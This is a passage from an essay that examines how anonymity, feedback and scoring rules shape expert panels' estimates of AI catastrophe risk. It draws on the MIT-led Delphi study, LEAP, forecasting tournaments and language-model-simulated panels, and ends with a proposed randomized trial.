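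Saeri and colleagues did measure agreement on a different set of questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Panelists answered on a five-point scale, and consensus required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and a majority to match it exactly. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, the maximum, 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when the median is at the top of the scale, at least half of the panelists must have chosen it, so the rating automatically meets or nearly meets the majority requirement.

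The published comments give some idea of why panelists changed or kept their ratings. One panelist raised their vulnerability rating for schools and universities from minimal to high after reading other experts' comments, explaining that student records are sensitive and that many schools lack the resources to oversee AI tools. Another decided that everyone was underestimating the danger and raised several ratings, even though the rest of the panel's were low. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

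These panelists were willing to disagree with an anonymous majority, but they may not be typical. The researchers published only three to five comments on each risk, and chose them partly because they were clear and distinctive. A panelist who moved her answer closer to the median would have had little reason to write about it.

Hiding names did not stop panelists from claiming authority. One defended a rating on the welfare of AI systems with the words "having published on the topic". Others mentioned their AI start-up, their security tests or their research on fairness. These claims can help other panelists work out who has first-hand knowledge, but nobody on the panel could check them.

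Some comments were also blunt. One panelist wrote that anyone who thought a group was invulnerable to false information had not thought the problem through. Postmes and Lea found more criticism of this kind in anonymous groups. A panelist who had rated a group invulnerable might change the rating because the criticism was right or because it stung, even though no one knew the rating was hers.

The comments in the sample feedback have no codenames, so panelists could not tell whether several came from the same person. The three comments that put the threshold at $20 billion a year may have come from three people or one. Someone who comments on many risks can therefore make an unusual view look common.

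### Named authors and unnamed answers

The paper lists 188 authors. Five of them ran the study, and many of the others were panelists. The acknowledgments name more than 50 other participants, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, also thanks those "who chose to remain anonymous". Readers can therefore see that a well-known researcher took part, but not whether she put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 2% or 60%.

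This arrangement keeps individual answers anonymous but ties the panelists' names to the group's result. In the press release, Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, describes the findings as "a call to arms" for the people who build and govern AI. A co-author who gave every risk a 1% chance of catastrophe would appear to endorse that message, and she could show that she disagreed only by publishing her own estimates.

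Saeri and colleagues write that they collected contributions anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which they say limits the influence of panelists' interests. But the researchers had to link each panelist's responses across rounds to fill in that person's earlier answers, so the panel had the quasi-anonymity that is usual in Delphi. They also published individual comments, some several paragraphs long.

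Anonymity can reduce the influence of some interests but conceal others. An employee of an AI company can give a high estimate without her employer finding out. But if she gives a low estimate because she owns shares in the company, readers can't take that into account. Nine of the panelists worked at companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Averaging protects against one panelist's interests better than anonymity does, because in a group of 120, changing one answer from 0% to 100% raises the average by less than one percentage point. Averaging doesn't help if many panelists share the same interest.

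The paper also says that the Delphi process reduces conformity and the effects of status, citing a guide to running Delphi surveys that Hasson, Keeney and McKenna published in a nursing journal in 2000. A methods guide is weak support for a claim about how people behave, and Deutsch and Gerard found that anonymity alone reduced conformity only slightly. The MIT-led study had no group whose members could see names, so it does not test the claim either.

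### Tournaments and debates

Other projects have made persuasion part of the exercise. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2025, describes a related adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

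Projects like these study whether argument changes people's minds, not whether identifying participants affects their answers. If someone who doubts that AI is dangerous keeps her risk estimate at 1% after a long debate, the arguments may have failed to convince her, or she may have been reluctant to back down in front of people who knew her earlier position.

Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from such projects ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own panel's figures. They explain that their Delphi study defined catastrophe much more leniently, as one million deaths rather than the tournament's threshold of about 800 million.

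### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of participants' reasons for their forecasts. They also found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement among experts contributed about equally to the variation in the experts' forecasts, so a report that gives only a median leaves out both.

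LEAP's waves differ from Delphi rounds because each wave mostly asks new questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Wave 8 was the first to ask for updates on a question from Wave 1, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Most questions therefore seem to have had no second round in which panelists' forecasts could converge. When panelists do update, it is hard to tell why. They may have read the group's earlier answers, which the institute publishes between waves, but they have also had months of news about AI.

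Wave 9, which asked about catastrophes, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports each group's median forecast and describes participants' reasons without naming anyone. It does not say whether panelists saw each other's forecasts. The table compares some of the experts' answers with the Delphi study's estimate for dangerous capabilities.

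| Panel and scenario | Harm | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, business as usual | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP, slow AI progress | Over 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
| LEAP, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 2030 | 1% (median) |
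| LEAP, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| LEAP, no particular scenario | An event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

The Delphi panel's estimate for 2030 is more than 20 times the LEAP experts' estimate under rapid progress. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since 10% of the world's population is about 800 million people.

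LEAP's question about smaller events allows a closer comparison. The experts' median estimate was that such an event, if it happens by 2050, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying this by their median probability of an event by 2050 gives roughly 16% by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's question covers harm from any kind of AI and requires only 50 deaths.

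The Delphi panel's estimates were higher than LEAP's, but the gap can't be attributed to anonymous feedback. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means. LEAP also asked about a single event, while at least one Delphi panelist seems to have added up losses over five years. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the way each project recruited its experts.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent, to within an order of magnitude, with estimates on forecasting platforms. This is a loose test, since an outside estimate of 2.2% would count as consistent with their 21.5%.

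One LEAP question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled each of several scenarios, so the panel's own opinions determined the correct answer. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the wording of its report after critics pointed out that this figure was not a probability of rapid progress. A panelist who thinks her colleagues are wrong about AI should still predict that they will vote according to their own views, so her answer can look like deference to the majority even if she has not changed her mind.

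### Panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Some smaller panels have estimated the separate steps that could lead to harm. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes two from 2025, each with two rounds. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems, assuming a 25% chance of success without AI. Barrett and colleagues asked their panel to estimate ten quantities in ransomware attacks, including the number of attackers and the size of the ransom.

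Murray and colleagues used two panels, whose average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. Part of this gap may reflect who was on each panel. But feedback can also keep panels' estimates apart, because each panel converges on its own average. A project with a single panel cannot detect this effect.

The MIT-led study has the same problem with its confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers to see how much the average varies. Bootstrapping usually treats the answers as independent, but by Round 3 the panelists had seen the same histograms and comments. A second panel that started with different arguments might have settled on a noticeably different figure. The interval does not allow for that, so it is probably too narrow.

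Barrett and colleagues' study gives the clearest figures on how much human panelists moved. The spread of the panelists' estimates, on the measure that Lorenz and Fritz use, fell by about a quarter between the first and second rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts moved toward the panel's average but did not say so in their written reasons, so organizers can't rely on those reasons to find out who followed the group. An expert may explain her new estimate entirely in terms of how attackers work, even if the average made her reconsider.

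Lorenz and Fritz do not examine what the experts knew about one another, so the fall in spread is not evidence of deference.

### Language models as panelists

Lorenz and Fritz (not the Lorenz who led the Zurich experiment) later replaced the experts with language models. They instructed a model to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. A model also acted as facilitator and summarized the panel's estimates and arguments without attributing them to particular specialists.

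In one test, panels based on either of two leading language models predicted how often AI systems would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their average errors on three sets of tasks were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, much smaller than those of simple rules such as predicting the average of the other systems. The panels made these predictions in a single round without feedback, so the test suggests that language models can make useful estimates but does not show whether a Delphi process improves them.

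When Lorenz and Fritz gave Barrett and colleagues' questions to these panels, feedback greatly increased agreement within each panel. Specialists simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. When different models simulated the same specialist, their answers differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 points after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

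Agreement can be misleading, as one question showed. The background material said that 30% of ransomware victims pay a ransom and that the ransom paid is $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated specialists in each panel started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the estimates for less capable AI systems came close to those of the human experts.

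## Applying the evidence to AI catastrophe probabilities

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, so published figures rest on judgment. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that estimated threats to civilization. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

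Beard and his co-authors also rated ten methods. Delphi, IDEA and similar procedures scored high to medium for rigor and medium for handling uncertainty. Simple surveys of experts scored medium for rigor and low for handling uncertainty, and individual opinions scored low to medium and very low, respectively. They recommended structured methods for AI in particular, but their ratings are informal judgments because they had no accuracy scores. The evidence for structured methods comes from questions with known answers, and much of it from students guessing almanac facts.

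### What changes when nobody knows the answer

When anonymous feedback helped Dalkey's students and Becker's online groups, people further from the truth revised their estimates more. They seem to have had some sense of how little they knew about telephones in Africa or candies in a jar, which they could have gained from being right and wrong about similar things before. Nobody has had that experience with AI catastrophes. A panelist who says 40% and one who says 0.1% may be equally confident, in which case the one who is more easily swayed will move, even if she is right.

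People move toward the majority's estimate even without a true answer to guide them, as Sherif found when he asked groups to judge how far a motionless light had moved. Organizers of AI panels can therefore expect feedback to bring estimates closer together, but they have much less reason to expect greater accuracy.

Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once". Setting a deadline doesn't help much with checking them. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a panelist who said 1% will have a better Brier score than one who said 20%, but both thought no catastrophe was the more likely outcome.

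Another difference is that the students had no reputation to protect on the diameter of Jupiter, whereas leading figures on both sides of the AI debate have argued their positions on a popular podcast, the source of the arguments analyzed in *Why They Disagree* (2025). Deutsch and Gerard's participants gave in to the group much less often after writing an answer down, and a position that someone has defended in public for years is probably even harder to give up. A panelist with such a position is less likely to defer to colleagues, but also less likely to learn from them. Anonymity lets her revise her estimate without colleagues noticing, though she will still know that she has changed her position.

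*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that gives some idea of how often people with known positions change their minds. Scholars who had done joint research with an opponent were asked whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The survey had no anonymous comparison, so it can't show whether hiding names would have helped.

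Experts may also stay silent to protect their reputations. David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. According to Beard and colleagues, most eventually gave him useful answers but would not let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such an event could harm their reputations. This is a good reason not to publish estimates under panelists' names, but it is a separate problem from deference to other panelists.

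Hiding panelists' names works best when they don't know each other. Beard and colleagues doubt that an anonymous online platform can make judgments independent in close-knit academic and technical communities. If a panelist bases her estimate on an argument she has published, or on tests that only her company runs, the others can more or less tell who she is. The problem is worse in small panels, because only one person in a panel of eight may hold a view that dozens of the 272 people in the MIT-led Delphi study may have shared.

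Organizers can measure how anonymous a panel was by asking panelists afterward to guess who wrote each rationale. With seven colleagues to choose from, random guesses would be right one time in seven, so if panelists were right half the time, the panel was hardly anonymous.

Deference may be the wrong concern when a panel contains groups with settled views. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

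At least some of this discussion was anonymous. In comments on the announcement, one participant remembered teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames", and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. That would fit the theory of Postmes, Spears and colleagues that people identify more with their group when they can't see individual differences. *Why They Disagree* offers another explanation, that the two sides have different models of what causes what. A panelist with such a model has little reason to change her estimate just because a colleague's is different.

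When a panel is split into two camps, the median can depend heavily on whom the organizers invite, and anonymity can't correct for that. If five of nine panelists say 0.1% and four say 20%, the median is 0.1%. Replacing one skeptic with someone from the other camp changes it to 20%.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the response format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds put it about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave a percentage. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect specialists and superforecasters less, but neither group had been tested. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 1,000. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that people tend to overweight tiny probabilities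 when a question draws attention to them and underweight them otherwise.

Feedback can add to the confusion. A panelist at 0.1% who sees a median of 10% and wants to move halfway toward it could answer about 5% or 1%, depending on whether she measures the gap as a difference or a ratio. A histogram with bars ten percentage points wide would put 0.1% and 9% in the same bar, hiding a ninetyfold disagreement.

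*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using expected frequencies for probabilities below 1%. It warns against comparing figures like "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because readers may think the larger number means a larger risk. A panel on AI catastrophe could ask in how many of 10,000 possible futures the catastrophe happens, and report everyone's answers as a number out of 10,000.

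### What can stand in for accuracy

One substitute is to check who is accurate on questions that resolve soon. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore does little to help organizers decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists.

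Beard and colleagues are skeptical of other ways to identify the better judges. The seed questions in Cooke's method would have to be about more ordinary events, and nobody knows how skill at predicting those relates to skill at predicting unprecedented ones. They also think peer ratings often mean little.

Asking experts the same question twice also gives results that are hard to interpret. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts about future sea level rise twice, two years apart, and forbade them to look up their first answers. An expert whose answer changed might have been guessing or might have learned something. For AI, the second is a real possibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. A researcher who gave the same date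 both times may have been consistent or just inattentive.

Karger and colleagues (2022) favor reciprocal scoring. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, so everyone gets a score within days instead of decades. They argue that, under the right rules, a forecaster's best strategy is to look for the most defensible answer, because the other team will do the same. But they acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

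The answers can also look like deference, as with LEAP's question about how the rest of the panel would vote. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and expects the other team to say 1% will get a better score by answering 1%. In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the risks better, or they may only have understood the other participants better.

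Organizers can check estimates for contradictions, such as a lower probability of war in the next three years than in the next year. This catches some errors, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

Another approach is to look for near-term events that would change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build simple networks of questions about such events in AI. Karger and colleagues propose measuring how useful each question is by taking the difference between the average catastrophe estimate if the event happens and the average if it doesn't, then dividing by the typical spread of forecasters' estimates within each case.

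For example, a panel might on average give a 12% chance of catastrophe if an AI system escapes its developer's control by 2028, and 4% if none does. If the standard deviations are 5 and 3 points, the measure is the 8-point difference divided by the average standard deviation of 4, or 2. For a question about who wins the World Series, it would be close to zero. When the useful questions resolve, organizers can score panelists on them to see how well they understand the early steps toward a catastrophe, though the scores would not show how well they understand the last step.

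The scoring rule matters when the near-term events are unlikely. Under the Brier score, a panelist who believes a probability is 1% but reports 0.1% to please a colleague worsens her expected score by only 0.00008. Reporting 59% when she believes 50% worsens it by 0.0081, a hundred times as much. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which penalizes these two concessions almost equally, by about 0.014 and 0.016.

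### How feedback can change the headline figure

Suppose five panelists put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The organizers show them either the median or the mean, without naming anyone, and each panelist moves their estimate halfway toward it.

| Feedback | Estimates afterward | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 2% | 10.5% |
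| The panel's median | 1.05%, 1.25%, 2%, 6%, 21% | 2% | 6.3% |
| The panel's mean | 5.3%, 5.5%, 6.3%, 10.3%, 25.3% | 6.3% | 10.5% |

When the panelists see the median, the panel's median stays the same but its mean falls by two-fifths. If they think in multiples instead of differences, the mean falls further, to 3.4%. When they see the mean, the mean stays the same but the median triples. The panelists learn nothing new about AI in either case. Whether the panel seems to have become less worried, more worried or neither depends on which figure the organizers show the panelists and which they report as the headline result.

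This could affect policy. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The mean in the example starts above that level and ends well below it. Their study also reports means, and its panelists disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. When panelists disagree this much, a few people's revisions can change the mean substantially. In the example, the panelist who said 40% accounts for 8 of the 10.5 percentage points in the original mean.

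The revised estimates also make the panel look more united. In the first round, the highest answer is 400 times the lowest, but after panelists see the median, the highest is only 20 times the lowest. Organizers should therefore publish the full distribution of answers from every round, so that readers can see how much of the final agreement was there at the start.

### Choices at each stage

The table gives the best-supported option at each stage of an AI panel.

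| Stage | Option | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private and written, before panelists see any answers | Strong | Each panelist has to research the question alone |
| Feedback | Every estimate, with reasons but no names | Mixed for giving reasons, weak for hiding names | Panelists can't easily tell who has relevant experience |
| Discussion | Led by a facilitator and focused on definitions and evidence | Moderate on questions with known answers, weak on AI risk | It takes time and can reveal who gave which estimate |
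| Final estimate | Private, with no need to agree | Moderate | Nobody has to defend a change, or a refusal to change |
| Publication | All estimates from every round without names, plus a separate list of panelists | Weak, and based more on reasoning than on experiments | Readers can't check a panelist's interests or record |

The first estimate matters most because organizers can't recover independent answers later. They should also test the wording before collecting any estimates. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft of their severity scale, and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Panelists still seem to have interpreted the final version differently, so it would help to ask each one to describe an event that would only just count as a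 catastrophe.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing names affects judgments. Reviewers rated a paper much more favorably when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it, but Seaver's groups scored almost the same with and without names. Hiding names still seems sensible for AI risk, because nobody became eminent in the field by correctly forecasting catastrophes. Organizers could keep some of the useful information that names carry by verifying a panelist's experience and describing it in general terms beside her rationale, for example "has tested AI systems for biological risks". In a small panel, even a general description may identify her.

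*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use the IDEA protocol to run the discussion. Experts estimate each part of a risk model at several levels of AI capability, which gives them something more specific to argue about than a single probability of catastrophe. The organizers combine the first estimates using a median to limit the influence of outliers. When the subject is catastrophe, the experts who gave the outlying estimates may have the most important information, so panelists should see those estimates too.

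The discussion also has to be quick enough to hold people's attention. One tournament participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Calls would be faster, but they would reveal who held which view.

Panelists shouldn't have to agree on a final estimate, because requiring agreement did not make Seaver's groups more accurate. The cybersecurity experts in Barrett's study never mentioned the group's average in their written reasons. Organizers could therefore ask panelists who revise their estimates what changed their minds, and offer choices such as an argument, the group's numbers, a misread question or recent news.

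Organizers can help readers allow for conflicts of interest by reporting results separately for people who work at AI companies, as long as that group is large enough that readers can't work out who said what. They could also let any panelist publish a signed dissent.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied to Beard and colleagues that better analyses of catastrophic risk will require large investments. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigor trades off against ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve both. Publishing first-round answers is one such improvement, because the organizers already have them.

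### A randomized test of names

Researchers could test whether seeing names changes how panelists revise their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, even though they couldn't test whether those estimates are right. They would recruit panels of eight, each with one member whom the others rate far above the rest. Each member would privately give estimates and reasons, then see all eight responses. Only half of the panels would see who wrote each response. Everyone would then revise their estimates in private.

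Some questions would be about AI catastrophes, and others about events whose outcomes would be known within a year. On both kinds, the researchers could measure how far the other seven panelists moved toward the prominent member's estimate. On the near-term questions, they could also measure accuracy. If showing names increased this movement without improving accuracy, the increase would probably be due to conformity. That would be a reason to suspect conformity on the catastrophe questions too, but not proof of it.

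Panelists influence one another, so each panel counts as a single observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² panels in each arm. Suppose panelists move an average of 30% of the way toward the prominent member when names are hidden, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between panels. If showing names raised the average to 40%, the difference would be half a standard deviation. Detecting it would take about 64 panels per arm, or 1,024 people in total. If 21% dropped out, as in the MIT-led study, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,300.

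The 272 people in that study would make only 34 panels, or 17 per arm. A trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. Even if it found no effect, naming the panelists could still have a sizable one.

Researchers could use fewer panels if every panel answered some questions with names shown and some without. If panels' results under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, 34 panels would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But panelists who had seen names beside arguments might recognize the same people's views once the names were gone. Every panel would therefore have to start with the questions answered without names, and the researchers could mistake the effects of practice or fatigue for an effect of names.

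If 272 people instead worked separately from the same prepared feedback, and only half of them saw names on it, researchers could detect a difference between the two groups of about a third of the standard deviation among individuals. But the trial would not show what happens when panelists answer each other's arguments.

Before randomly assigning experts in any of these designs, the researchers should ask all of them to consent to being named. If they asked only those assigned to the named condition, the experts with the most to lose might refuse, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.
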